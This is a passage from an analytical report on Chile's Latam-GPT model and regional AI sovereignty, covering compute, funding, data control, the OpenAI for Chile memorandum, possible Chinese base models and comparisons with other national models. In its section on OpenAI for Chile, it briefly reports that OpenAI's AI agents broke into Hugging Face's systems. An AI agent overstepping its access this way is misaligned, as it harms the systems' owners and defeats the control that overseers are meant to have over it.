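which is perfectly manageable. Repeating Meta's original training, at 7 million chip-hours, would take it about eight years. CENIA could use the supercomputer to stop renting from Amazon or Microsoft for jobs like the last one, but it would still need someone else's base model.

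Chile has other plans for public computing power. InvestChile's *Chile boosts artificial intelligence with supercomputing program* (2024) announced up to $7 million for national AI infrastructure. One winner was SCAI-Lab, a consortium led by the University of Chile whose partners include CENIA and Tarapacá, according to CMM's *U. of Chile together with 64 institutions join forces to boost AI*. The consortium will put its machines in Santiago and offer computing power for both training models and running finished ones, according to Inria Chile. (Inria Chile's figure of "$7 billion" in state funding must be in Chilean pesos, which is roughly the same $7 million.) CENIA is also exploring a supercomputing collaboration with the University of La Serena, as El Mostrador's *Impulsan colaboración para fortalecer el supercómputo y la inteligencia artificial en Coquimbo* (2026) reports.

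These centres will help researchers with smaller jobs, but they won't work together as one large machine, because the links between Arica and Santiago are far slower than the cables inside a data centre. For training large models, Chile would probably do better to put the money into one centre.

### How little computing power the region has

The 2026 edition of the Latin American AI Index, which covers 20 countries, shows why sharing within the region would only go so far. Brazil has 87.7% of the region's graphics chips and 92% of its processing capacity, according to TeleSemana's report on the index, and El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026) gives the same 92%. Germany's capacity is 29 times Brazil's. If that refers to total capacity, as it seems to, Germany has

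29 × 0.92 = about 27 times the capacity of all 20 countries together

and more than 300 times that of the 19 countries other than Brazil, which share the remaining 8%. Chile comes first in the index overall, but its computers have to come out of that 8%.

A regional project that wanted to leave American cloud providers would therefore have to use machines in Brazil, at least for now. The work would stay in Latin America, but a Chilean or Peruvian institution would still depend on another country's machines and budget decisions.

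At the presentation of the index, the telecommunications economist Raúl Katz said that the region has enough infrastructure to run AI models at the level of demand expected around the end of the decade. If he is right, the shortage mainly affects training, and it is reasonable for the region to aim first to run open-weight models on its own machines.

Latin America has even less control over chips. Nvidia designs the processors the team planned around, factories in East Asia make them, and US export rules determine who may buy the most powerful ones. Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, said at the same event that her government was studying how to enter the semiconductor industry, given the country's minerals and mining tradition. "We should have started earlier," she said. Selling copper or lithium to chip makers would give Chile a place in the supply chain, but no control over who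 gets the chips.

### Who pays

The initial $550,000 came from within the region, but reports disagree about who gave how much. AFP names CAF and CENIA's own resources as the main sources, and Euronews says CAF gave the larger part. Valverde says CENIA provided the full amount and CAF's money was additional. Rivero gives the most specific split, about $300,000 from CENIA and $250,000 from CAF. In all of these accounts, no foreign company could have ended the project by cancelling a grant.

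The balance of funding has since shifted. Microsoft's credits, the only large new contribution with a published figure, are worth nearly half as much as the original budget. Soto and colleagues put the total investment mobilized at close to $3 million, but that figure is hard to check without a breakdown and may include donated computing time and staff.

Two other sources of money appeared in November 2026, though neither seems to be for Latam-GPT. ABC Color's *Iberoamérica crea una alianza para impulsar una inteligencia artificial propia* (2026) reports that twenty Ibero-American countries launched an alliance for ethical AI and "digital and linguistic sovereignty", with voluntary contributions of up to €500,000 a year. Argentina and Paraguay did not join. The European Union and Latin America also began a €3 million supercomputing project that includes language models for Latin American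 Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *UE y LATAM cooperarán en IA y supercomputación* (2026). The money must also fund earthquake and tsunami simulations and work on how climate change affects coffee, so the share for language models may be modest.

National budgets are the weakest point. Of the 20 countries in the 2026 index, 17 have an AI strategy, but only Brazil and Colombia have given theirs a budget. Chile, which leads the index and coordinates Latam-GPT, has not. Brookings argues that sovereignty in AI depends on the political will to pay for it over the long term, and by that measure most governments in the region have done no more than publish a strategy. A grant of half a million dollars can produce one model, but keeping it current would take a similar sum every year or two.

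### Who controls the data

Latin America has more control over the training text than over any other part of Latam-GPT, but that control is split between the institutions that supplied the text and CENIA. Each library, university or ministry still has its originals and can give them to somebody else or refuse to. CENIA holds the assembled corpus and in practice decides what happens to it.

The agreements between CENIA and its contributors do not appear to be public. An outsider can't tell whether a library allowed its text into one model or all later versions, or whether it expected commercial use, which the model card explicitly invites. IntelliNews reports that some of the material came from private sources, and permission to use it for one purpose may not cover another. The ethics team's job included checking that the project respected contributors' conditions, but this meant CENIA was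 checking its own compliance.

Partners also can't remove their text from version 1.0. A library could presumably ask CENIA to delete its files and leave them out of version 2.0, depending on its agreement. But the documents' effect on the existing model is spread over billions of parameters, and the reliable way to remove it is to retrain the model without them. Even then, copies of the old model would stay in circulation. The region benefits because the model's foreign suppliers can't recall those copies, but neither could an Indigenous community that regretted sharing its stories.

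The corpus has not been published. Publishing it would let researchers check what the model learned and let other Latin American teams train on it. But Meta, Google and Alibaba could train on it too, and the region would lose exclusive control of the one ingredient those companies can't easily get elsewhere. CENIA has promised to publish the corpus, so it seems to have chosen openness over exclusivity, but it is unclear whether the partners agreed to that.

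Copyright law also puts local teams at a disadvantage. TeleSemana reports that, according to the 2026 index, the lack of specific rules on text and data mining (copying large numbers of documents for computer analysis) creates a legal risk and makes local training more expensive. Latam-GPT worked around this through agreements with partners, but that limited the size of its corpus. Foreign companies can copy the region's public web pages under their home countries' rules, so the uncertainty probably affects them less. The index suggests rules suited to research, which would let CENIA collect more text but give partners less say over how others use their archives.

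(CENIA helps to produce the index, which names Latam-GPT as an example of the shared public goods the region needs. The compute figures don't flatter Chile, but the policy advice isn't disinterested.)

### Does the outside dependence defeat the purpose?

In La Tercera, Manuel Reyes called the model a valuable step, but his objection about outside infrastructure is factually correct and becomes more serious with time. Newer models already beat version 1.0 on most of the available tests, so CENIA needs a better base model and another training run to keep up. The chips and the base model will again come from abroad, and the cloud probably will too. Without access to these, the region would still fully control the models it has already downloaded, but few people would soon want to use them.

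Soto responds that an open model lets institutions build on it as well as use it. He said this "makes it regional infrastructure and not a product", in a remark that TEKIOS repeats from the site Portal Innova. That claim is too strong while the model runs on Azure under Meta's terms. He was more accurate in June 2025, when Marca Chile quoted him as saying that the region should develop capabilities "to have some independence".

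There is some independence. Suppose Microsoft closed CENIA's account tomorrow. CENIA could move the weights to another host, probably within days, and users would get the same answers as before. A ministry that relied on a closed foreign model could not do that, because it would have no copy to move. (Chile's government signed an agreement with OpenAI on public services in November 2026, as 24 Horas' *Chile y OpenAI sellan inédito acuerdo en Latinoamérica para modernizar servicios públicos* (2026) reports, so it may soon have more at stake in that kind of dependence than in Azure.)

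Part of this protection comes from Meta rather than CENIA, since anyone could have downloaded plain Llama. The project's own contribution is the corpus and the people who know how to use it, neither of which is tied to Llama. Because the corpus is ordinary text, the team could train a French, Chinese or Swiss open-weight model on it, though this would need another training run and another round of experiments. The project could therefore replace Meta as its supplier, as long as somebody keeps publishing good weights.

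Latin America may find the people hardest to keep, because they can earn more abroad, and they won't be easy to replace. All 20 countries in the index have master's programmes in AI and 14 have doctorates, but Katz complained that universities aren't producing the professionals the industry will need.

Across the eight layers, the region's control is strongest over training data and weakest over chips:

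| Layer | Who controls it now | What the region could lose | What it would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, its manufacturers and US export authorities | New purchases | Chips already installed |
| Data centre | Amazon for the first training run, Microsoft now; Tarapacá's machine does not seem to be running | Cloud accounts and credits | The choice of another host |
| Base model | Meta | Access to newer versions | Every downloaded copy of Llama 3.1 |
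| Training data | CENIA for the corpus, partners for their originals | Partners' consent to later use | The text that partners continue to share |
| Licence | Meta, under Californian law | The rights of users who break the terms or sue over Llama | The rights of users who comply |
| Funding | CENIA and CAF for the initial cash, Microsoft for the credits | The credits, after February 2027 | Whatever CAF and governments choose to pay |
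| Skilled people | The engineers themselves, and whoever employs them | Staff who leave for better-paid jobs | The skills of those who stay |
| Running service | CENIA on Azure, or anyone else who hosts the weights | The Azure service | A model that runs on any machine with enough memory, about 140 GB for the weights alone |

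## Where does it place the region between US and Chinese AI?

For now, Latam-GPT leaves the region on the American side. Its base model and cloud are American, and in November 2026 Chile's government signed an agreement with OpenAI. The best open-weight models now come from China, so CENIA could build a later version on one of them, though it would probably gain less than the rankings suggest. So far, the region doesn't seem to have won better terms from anyone by having its own model.

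### What people in the region use now

Latin Americans use AI more than people in most developing countries do. TeleSemana gives Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people using AI in five countries in the second quarter of 2026. Costa Rica's was the highest at 29.7%, above the Global North's 28.8%. Colombia followed with 25.9%, Chile with 24% and Mexico with 21.4%. The average was 18.8% worldwide and 16.2% in the Global South.

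These estimates count people regardless of which product they use, and there doesn't seem to be a good public breakdown by company. Most of these people very probably use American chatbots. OpenAI's *Argentina's AI opportunity* says millions of Argentinians use ChatGPT each week and that use more than tripled in a year, though these are OpenAI's own figures, from a page promoting its plans there.

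Business use is harder to judge. The US International Trade Administration's guide for exporters, *Chile Artificial Intelligence*, cites a market researcher's finding that 78% of Chilean companies are integrating AI or "exploring options", but the second group could include companies that have only discussed using it. Corvalán (2026), in *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA*, reports that Chile still lags in business adoption despite leading the regional index, which seems closer to the truth.

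Latam-GPT is far behind the models that most of these people use. Meta released its base model, Llama 3.1, in July 2024, more than two years before the current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual reasoning puzzles, give some idea of the progress since then. OpenAI's o3, nine months newer than Llama 3.1, scored 3% when Chollet and colleagues (2025) published *ARC-AGI-2*. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to results that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Puzzle scores are a poor guide to a model's knowledge of Chilean history, but an agency that wants software to work through complicated paperwork would notice the difference.

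### OpenAI for Chile

Science Minister Ximena Lincolao and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a memorandum of understanding in California. 24 Horas dates the signing to Monday, 16 November 2026, and OpenAI announced the partnership the next day under the name OpenAI for Chile. The newspaper El Mercurio obtained the three-page text. Its account, which appears in GDA's *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026), lists these plans:

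- OpenAI will help train civil servants to use AI.
- The two sides will look at using ChatGPT Work, ChatGPT Edu, the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI's cybersecurity and health products in public bodies.
- Chilean startups will get support, which according to 24 Horas means mentoring and access to technology.
- OpenAI's representatives will meet the ministry every month.

24 Horas adds that the joint committee will judge success by the time people save, the quality of services and how satisfied users are.

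Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*, describes the memorandum as non-binding. It doesn't commit OpenAI to investing or putting infrastructure in Chile, or Chile to a minimum purchase. Constantin says the two sides will explore using AI in the science ministry's own paperwork. The memorandum also mentions health, education and economic development, so the work could extend well beyond that ministry.

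The first stage of Chile's agreement with OpenAI is free, but public bodies will have to pay for specific projects, according to El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026). Software companies often sell this way, and it could make Chile dependent on OpenAI before it buys anything. By the time an agency negotiates a paid contract, its staff will know OpenAI's tools and may have organized their work around them, which makes a rival's offer less attractive even at a lower price.

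Most of the criticism in Chile has been about data. Gael Yeomans, an opposition member of Congress, wants to know whether OpenAI will have access to Chileans' data and for what purpose. The memorandum leaves the handling of data to future contracts. In El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao, muéstrenos lo que firmó* (2026), a columnist objects to signing before the terms are known, because Chile can withdraw from a memorandum but can't take back personal data once it has been shared. Nothing in El Mercurio's account suggests that Chile has already handed over data, so an accusation would be premature, but the concern is a good reason to publish the contracts before anyone signs them.

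Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist who holds Chile's national prize for applied sciences, asked whether the country wants to depend on "a company with so little ethics". On the day of the signing, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over alleged safety failures. The suit followed a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts Latam-GPT's weights.

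Supporters mostly talk about better services. Patricio Cofré, a partner at the consultancy EY, expects simpler paperwork for citizens, provided there are clear rules on data and measurable results. Puranoticia's *Presidente Kast respalda citación de Alvarado a ministra Lincolao* (2026) reports that President Kast responded to the critics while in Shenzhen, China. In T13's *Presidente Kast defiende a Lincolao tras acuerdo con OpenAI* (2026), he says that people who don't want to open up to the world are on the wrong path. His reply doesn't address Yeomans or Baeza-Yates, because one asked about the terms and the other objected to this particular supplier.

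Lincolao said after the signing that Chileans are "not passengers" but "creators of sovereign technology". Boric could have said this with more justification at the launch of Latam-GPT, because the memorandum gives Chile no control over a model, its licence, its servers or its price. It could improve civil servants' skills, but mostly in using OpenAI's products.

### What the US export programme offers

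The US Commerce Department supports the partnership through its American SI Exports Program, in which OpenAI is an "anchor partner". "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI since September 2026. The programme is apparently the one the department ran earlier in the year as the American AI Exports Program.

The American AI Exports Program goes back to an executive order of July 2025. American companies form consortia and propose "full-stack" packages of hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security, and applications for fields such as health or education. The US Department of Commerce invited proposals from April to June 2026 (*Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals*, 2026). US officials then present the approved packages to foreign governments and companies, according to the International Trade Administration's *American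 AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*.

The program's formal benefits go to American sellers. *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, lists faster reviews of export licences and priority access to federal credit. Foreign buyers may benefit indirectly by getting restricted chips sooner and paying for them with cheaper loans, which could help a lot in a region with as little computing power as Latin America.

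A full package would make a government depend on one consortium for its chips, data centre, base model and running service, which are four of the eight layers of an AI system. If the government later fell out with one member, it might find it hard to replace that member alone. By contrast, CENIA has already moved Latam-GPT from Amazon's cloud to Microsoft's.

The US government also wants to reduce other countries' reliance on AI from America's adversaries, which Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* notes is one of the programme's stated goals. But the programme would have those countries rely on American AI instead. A Chilean official can reasonably prefer that, but it isn't what Boric's government meant by sovereignty.

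Chile hasn't bought such a package. With no purchases and no infrastructure in the memorandum, the programme's support looks mainly diplomatic so far.

### What Kast's government has done about Latam-GPT

Kast's government doesn't seem to have made any public decision about Latam-GPT since taking office in March 2026. It hasn't cancelled or disowned the project, but no new state money for a version 2.0 has appeared. The project's main new support is the Microsoft credits, which came through an agreement with CENIA, not with the ministry.

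Lincolao's remarks suggest that Latam-GPT isn't central to her thinking. In a September interview, GDA's *Es importante que Chile cree tecnología* (2026), she said of Latin America, including Chile, that "adoption has grown, but we are not creating", though she acknowledged that some areas had made progress. Neither she nor the interviewer mentioned Latam-GPT, which had been available for download for almost four months.

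Lincolao's reason for wanting Chile to create technology is nonetheless close to CENIA's. She argued that people who build a technology understand its risks better, and that a country that builds nothing will only worry about risks that others have created. Rodrigo Durán of CENIA similarly said that nobody can regulate what they don't understand. The two governments disagree more about who should build the technology than about whether building it matters. Lincolao talks mostly about startups and laws that make experiments easier, while Boric's government supported a shared public model.

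The budget is a worse sign. Kast's government proposed cutting the science ministry's budget by 7.4% for 2027, from 588.8 billion pesos to 545.4 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Disminución de recursos para Becas Chile* (2026). At about 1,010 pesos to the dollar, the cut is about $43 million, nearly 80 times Latam-GPT's original budget. A fund for scientific equipment would lose up to 82%. None of the reported cuts is specific to Latam-GPT, but CENIA gets some of its money from the national research agency, which is funded through the ministry's budget.

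A congressional subcommittee rejected the ministry's budget by three votes to two, with one abstention, according to El Mostrador's *Subcomisión Mixta de Presupuestos rechaza partida del Ministerio de Ciencia para 2027* (2026). The full Congress votes afterwards, so the rejection isn't final. The government could pay for another Latam-GPT, at $550,000, out of almost any version of this budget. If it doesn't, the most likely reason is that it has other priorities.

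### Argentina made a different kind of deal

In Argentina's best-known dealings with OpenAI, the company signed a letter of intent with Sur Energy, an energy company, to explore a large data centre in the country. Sur Energy would develop the power supply and infrastructure and put together a consortium that includes a cloud company. OpenAI welcomed the chance to become an "offtaker", a customer that commits to buying the centre's computing power.

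So OpenAI would be a buyer in Argentina and a seller in Chile. A country that hosts a data centre can tax it, regulate it and decide how much electricity it gets, and the owners can't easily move the building. That would give Argentina some leverage that Chile doesn't get from a training programme. But the data centre could serve users anywhere, and Argentina would have no more say over OpenAI's models than before.

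Both documents are statements of intent, and the data centre has not been built. The countries dealt with OpenAI separately, although they share a border and have similar interests in cheap computing and fair data terms.

### Could the next version start from a Chinese model?

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) shows Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot, leading the open-weight models on an independent index. CENIA could in principle train Kimi further on the regional corpus.

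The first obstacle is size. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters. It uses only some 32 billion of them for any given token, so it would need less computation than Llama 70B, but the team would have to hold all of them in memory. Training commonly needs 16 bytes per parameter, or about 16 terabytes for the whole model. The 128 H200 chips in the team's plans have 18 terabytes in total, which leaves far too little memory for the rest of the job.

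A smaller model is more realistic. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, one of the models in vgaraujov's test, has 27 billion parameters. Cost rises in proportion to parameters, so retraining it on the same 300 billion tokens would take

27 ÷ 70 × $350,000 = about $135,000

at the prices assumed for Latam-GPT. The same calculation gives about $155,000 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. Either would fit within Microsoft's $250,000 in credits if the whole amount were still available, so American credits could pay for retraining a Chinese model. (The team would want a version from before fine-tuning, which developers don't always publish.)

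But at this size the Chinese model isn't clearly the better choice. Gemma beat Qwen on all of vgaraujov's Spanish tests that worked properly. On LatamQA, older Kimi and Qwen models had wider gaps between Spain and Latin America than several American and French ones. Chinese developers may lead the overall rankings because their models are strong in coding and mathematics, which matter less to this project.

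**Licence terms** favour the Chinese models. Alibaba has released many Qwen models under Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek has used the similarly permissive MIT licence. Neither licence has Llama's naming rule or its ban on running critical infrastructure. Moonshot required services built on Kimi K2 to display the model's name only if they had more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, and no service based on Latam-GPT is likely to reach either threshold soon.

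The political content of Chinese models is a drawback, though a team can reduce it. China requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese models often refuse questions about Tiananmen Square or repeat the government's position on Taiwan. That matters in Paraguay and Guatemala, which have diplomatic relations with Taiwan. A school assistant in Asunción that described Taiwan as a Chinese province would contradict Paraguay's foreign policy.

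Many refusals come from fine-tuning, so a team that starts from the base version and writes its own fine-tuning examples would avoid many of them. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions it had refused, and published the result. A slant in the original training text is harder to find and remove. CENIA would need to test for it with a fixed set of political questions, and should ask a model with an American base the same questions.

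US pressure is harder to estimate. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" copying from American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. There is no sign that anyone in Washington has told CENIA which base model to use, and Microsoft itself has offered DeepSeek's models on Azure. But even without a threat, a Chilean ministry that wants cheap American credit or restricted chips might prefer not to have a Chinese model at the centre of its best-known AI project, and that could influence the decision.

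Supply from China isn't guaranteed either. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would restrict the deployment of some models overseas, but it exempts technology already released as open source and would simplify licensing for future open-source exports. The weights CENIA can download today therefore look safe, but later ones would depend on government approval as well as the developer's plans. Alibaba launched its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*.

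Chinese companies sell cloud services in the region. Huawei has run a cloud centre in Chile since 2019, and Alibaba opened one in Mexico in 2025. But there doesn't seem to be a Chinese counterpart to OpenAI for Chile, or any Chinese company among Latam-GPT's main backers.

CENIA could retrain two or three small models on a sample of the corpus, say 10 billion tokens each, and compare them. By the same arithmetic, each run would cost about $5,000. The comparison would be a better basis for choosing between an American and a Chinese base model than either company's reputation.

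### Did having a model help anyone bargain?

Boric's line about the table implied that a region with its own model would have more influence over others. In principle, a model can help a buyer in the same way as any other alternative:

highest price worth paying = value of the foreign service − net value of the best alternative

Suppose a closed foreign service would be worth $1 million a year to a ministry, and a free open-weight model would be worth $700,000 after hosting costs. The ministry shouldn't pay more than $300,000 for the foreign service. Latam-GPT lowers that limit only if it is worth more than $700,000 to the ministry, which means more than Gemma, Qwen or any other model the ministry could download. Based on its scores so far, it usually wouldn't be, so it adds little bargaining power beyond what foreign open-weight models already provide. A job that needed obscure regional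 facts could be an exception.

The OpenAI memorandum fits this. Nothing in the reported terms looks like a concession to a country that has its own model. Constantin mentions Malta, where OpenAI agreed in May 2026 to free ChatGPT Plus for citizens, and Abu Dhabi, which signed four deals covering permits and investments. Chile got an agreement to explore things together. (Abu Dhabi also has its own language models, but it has a great deal of money to invest too, which probably counted for more.)

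Microsoft's credits are the best evidence on the other side, because an outside company offered something it wouldn't have offered without Latam-GPT. But the sponsorship is modest, and a discount for Chilean hospitals or a promise to keep their data in the country would be more convincing.

Chile hasn't yet negotiated its contracts with OpenAI, so they could still include such terms. But the ministry is poorly prepared to negotiate them. The government's spokesman, Gonzalo Arenas, admitted that the ministry "has not worked as we hoped", and the presidency has had to send staff to help. A few CENIA engineers on the negotiating team might be worth more than the model itself, because they would know what the service costs to run and which promises are hard to keep.

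There is some activity on rule-making but no clear influence. Lincolao and a group of legislators took the debate on Chile's AI bill to Washington in September, visiting NASA and the White House. They went to collect other countries' experience with standards and governance, according to Corvalán (2026), in *Con visitas a la NASA y a la Casa Blanca*. There is no report that they persuaded anyone to change their rules. Lincolao wants international standards and mutually recognized certificates. She also says that the new bill provides for evaluating frontier models, which Chile could only do with people who know how to test one. If CENIA's staff ended up doing that work, it would link building a model to having a say in the rules, though only over what happens in Chile.

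Latam-GPT's influence is probably easiest to argue for within Latin America. El Ciudadano's *Latam-GPT Project* reports that Costa Rica's government joined by signing a memorandum with Chile's science ministry. This is one of the few clear agreements between governments in a project built mostly on institutions. El Economista's *América Latina quiere desarrollar IA propia* (2026) describes a wider push for shared infrastructure and common rules on data. Even large countries have reason to share, since Mexico is the region's second-largest economy but has only 2% of the region's identified graphics chips.

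A common position would show up in joint contracts or compatible laws, but there are few signs of either. Deslandes notes that Peru's law and Brazil's draft take a similar approach, but T13 reports that Kast's government called Boric's version "incongruous" and is replacing it. Lincolao said in September that countries would have a better chance of competing with the great powers if they worked together, but two months later she signed with OpenAI on behalf of Chile alone.

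Chile's lead in AI may even have made it a more attractive customer for US companies. The US export guide cites CENIA's regional index, in which Chile came first in 2025, as evidence of "opportunities for U.S. AI-related products and services".

### Dependence or ordinary hedging?

A critic could argue that Latam-GPT gives a local name to Chile's reliance on American companies. Chile launched a sovereign model built on one of Meta's, moved it to Microsoft's cloud, and then invited OpenAI into its ministries. Each step was voluntary and probably sensible on its own, but in this view, together they leave the state with more American suppliers and hardly more ability to refuse them.

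Kast's supporters could answer that middle-sized countries normally do this. Chile can't build a frontier model, and civil servants who wait for one will fall behind. It makes sense to use the best service on the market while keeping a cheaper local option and the people who understand it. China buys more of Chile's exports than any other country, so good relations with both the US and China matter more to it than a consistent theory of sovereignty. Carney gave a similar reason for Canada's cooperation with other democracies on AI.

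The hedging argument is right about the motives, but Chile's hedge is weak because almost all of its suppliers are exposed to the same political decision by the US government. If OpenAI raised its prices, Chile could fall back on Latam-GPT or another open-weight model, at least for simple tasks. But if the US government restricted AI services to Chile, OpenAI and Azure could become unavailable at once, and CENIA would be left with the weights it had downloaded and very few chips in the country to run them on.

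The government could improve it without a new national model by insisting on contracts that let agencies export their data and leave without penalty, keeping tested copies of several open-weight models from different countries, and paying for enough local hardware to run one of them. Two H200 chips would cost about $90,000 at the server price assumed for Arica and would keep a 70-billion-parameter model running for a small number of essential users. The government has announced none of this so far, so "dependence" is the more accurate word for now.

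## How does it compare with other national and regional models?

Latam-GPT involved institutions from more countries than most comparable projects and had a much smaller budget. But other teams have published far more about their models, and a Basque group that also started from Llama 3.1 70B got much larger gains. Switzerland has the most control because it trained its own model from scratch, but that model scores below Llama on most tests, including one about Switzerland.

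### Switzerland trained its own model

Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, and first released it in September 2025. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the model, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both were trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the text was in languages other than English.

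The larger version took about 6 million chip-hours on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips at once. That figure excludes failures and restarts. The team estimates that repeating the run with normal interruptions would take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or about 8.8 million chip-hours. Even the 6 million figure is 68 times the estimate for Latam-GPT's continued pretraining, and at $4 per chip-hour it would cost $24 million.

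Switzerland controls nearly every layer of Apertus except the chips. The machines, base model, training code and engineers are Swiss, and the Apache 2.0 licence has none of Llama's naming rules. Support is also fairly steady. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* lists more than 10 million chip-hours of initial computing time, and the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland* reports 20 million francs (roughly $25 million) in funding for 2025 to 2028. Both figures cover the whole Swiss AI programme, so Apertus gets only part of each.

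The team published its training code, data preparation scripts, tests and intermediate versions of the model. It used only openly available text and excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. It also applied the January 2025 opt-outs to older copies of those sites.

It also tried to stop the model from reciting its training text, using a method called the Goldfish objective. Ordinary training scores the model's prediction of every token. The Goldfish objective skips some tokens, using the 50 tokens before each one to decide, so it skips the same ones every time a passage appears. Because the model isn't trained to predict those tokens in that passage, it tends to depart from the original text when it starts to recite.

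To check this, the team inserted passages from old books into the training text up to 128 times each. On average, the model reproduced them no better than passages it had never seen. But it largely recited 22 of the 10,672 passages tested, from works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays. The web has many copies of these works with slightly different line breaks, which put the gaps in different places. A library deciding whether to lend its archive to CENIA might well ask for the same method.

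The Swiss team's fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model scored 69.6% on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 87.5%. On the maths problems in MGSM, the Swiss model scored 64.3% and Llama 86.0%. Latam-GPT was only ten points behind an older Llama on the Spanish version of MGSM. The two comparisons aren't exact, but Latam-GPT, despite some forgetting, probably kept more of Llama's maths ability than the Swiss team built from scratch.

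Hernández-Cano and colleagues also wrote SwitzerlandQA, a test of regional knowledge in English and the four national languages. Apertus scored 67.2%, Llama 3.3 scored 74.3%, and Google's much smaller Gemma 3 27B scored 71.0%. These results don't show whether training on local archives would help, because the team listed some possible Swiss collections but didn't use them in pretraining. They do show that a foreign model can answer questions about a country more accurately than a model the country owns almost entirely.

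Apertus did better than Llama in Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language. When translating standard written Romansh into German, Apertus scored 44.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, while Llama scored 35.6.

Version 1.5 of Apertus came out in July 2026. CSCS (2026) says it accepts images and sound as well as text, and reports that a Basel newsroom uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. According to Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the team trained the larger model on another 2 trillion tokens. The team released version 1.5 before the technical report and test results were ready, much as CENIA did with Latam-GPT, but it had already documented version 1.0 in over a hundred pages.

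AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an outside review of the public training-data summary that EU law requires, gave the summary 87% for transparency and 84% for usefulness.

Use of the Swiss model Apertus is growing, though opinions of it differ. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports more than four million downloads in a year and at least 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino is moving its translation of administrative documents to Apertus, partly because its migration office handles sensitive papers in several languages. But Liip, a Zurich agency that tested Apertus for answering citizens' questions, hasn't used it for clients, because the model's answers stray too often from the sources provided. An engineer at a company that does use Apertus estimates that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best US models when it launched.

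### Other models trained from scratch

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Spain's Salamandra on about 13 trillion tokens of computer code and text in 35 European languages. It also has a larger related model, ALIA-40b. Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the smaller Salamandra with their own 8-billion-parameter model, Apertus, and with EuroLLM-22B, from a European consortium. On INCLUDE, a set of regional exam questions in 44 languages, Salamandra scored 42.1%, Apertus 54.3% and EuroLLM 53.7%. On MGSM, a maths test, Salamandra scored 9.6% and the other two about 50%. A rival team ran these tests, but such a large gap in maths is hard to explain by the choice of questions.

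South Korea has spent more and set a stricter rule. In 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by companies, to compete for public computing power and data. The budget is several hundred million dollars, and the ministry eliminates teams at regular reviews. It wants models that Korean teams have trained from scratch, a requirement Latam-GPT would not meet. In January 2026 it dropped the team led by Naver, the country's main search company, partly because its model reused a component from Alibaba's Qwen.

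InkubaLM, which the South African company Lelapa AI published in 2024, is at the other extreme. It has 0.4 billion parameters and was trained on about 2.4 billion tokens, mostly in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, isiZulu and isiXhosa. By the formula used for Latam-GPT, one pass through that text takes about 1/20,000 as much computation as training Latam-GPT. A small team can therefore train a model from scratch if it accepts a very limited one. InkubaLM can help translate or classify text in these languages, but it would not be expected to handle as wide a range of questions as a 70-billion-parameter model.

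### Southeast Asia keeps changing its base model

SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) is probably the closest parallel to Latam-GPT, since a small, relatively rich country builds models for a large region with many governments. AI Singapore, a national programme based at the National University of Singapore, runs the project. Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, places it within a S$70 million programme (about US$52 million) that also funds a second national model, MERaLiON.

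AI Singapore trained the first version from scratch in 2023. Leslie Teo, who leads the work, told Computer Weekly that Southeast Asian material made up 13% of its training data, compared with 0.5% for Meta's Llama 2. He also wanted to avoid copyright problems, and Meta hadn't disclosed where Llama 2's text came from. After that the team mostly adapted other developers' models:

- **Version 2 (2024):** Meta's Llama 3.
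- **Version 3 (2024):** Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, including the same 70-billion-parameter base that CENIA used.
- **Version 4 (2025):** Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. *OpenSeal* (2026) gives about 500 billion tokens of further training for the Gemma version and 100 billion for the Qwen one.
- **Version 4.5 (May 2026):** Qwen3.6 27B, according to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*.
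- **Version 4.8 (September 2026):** Nvidia's Nemotron 3.

There is also a version based on Apertus.

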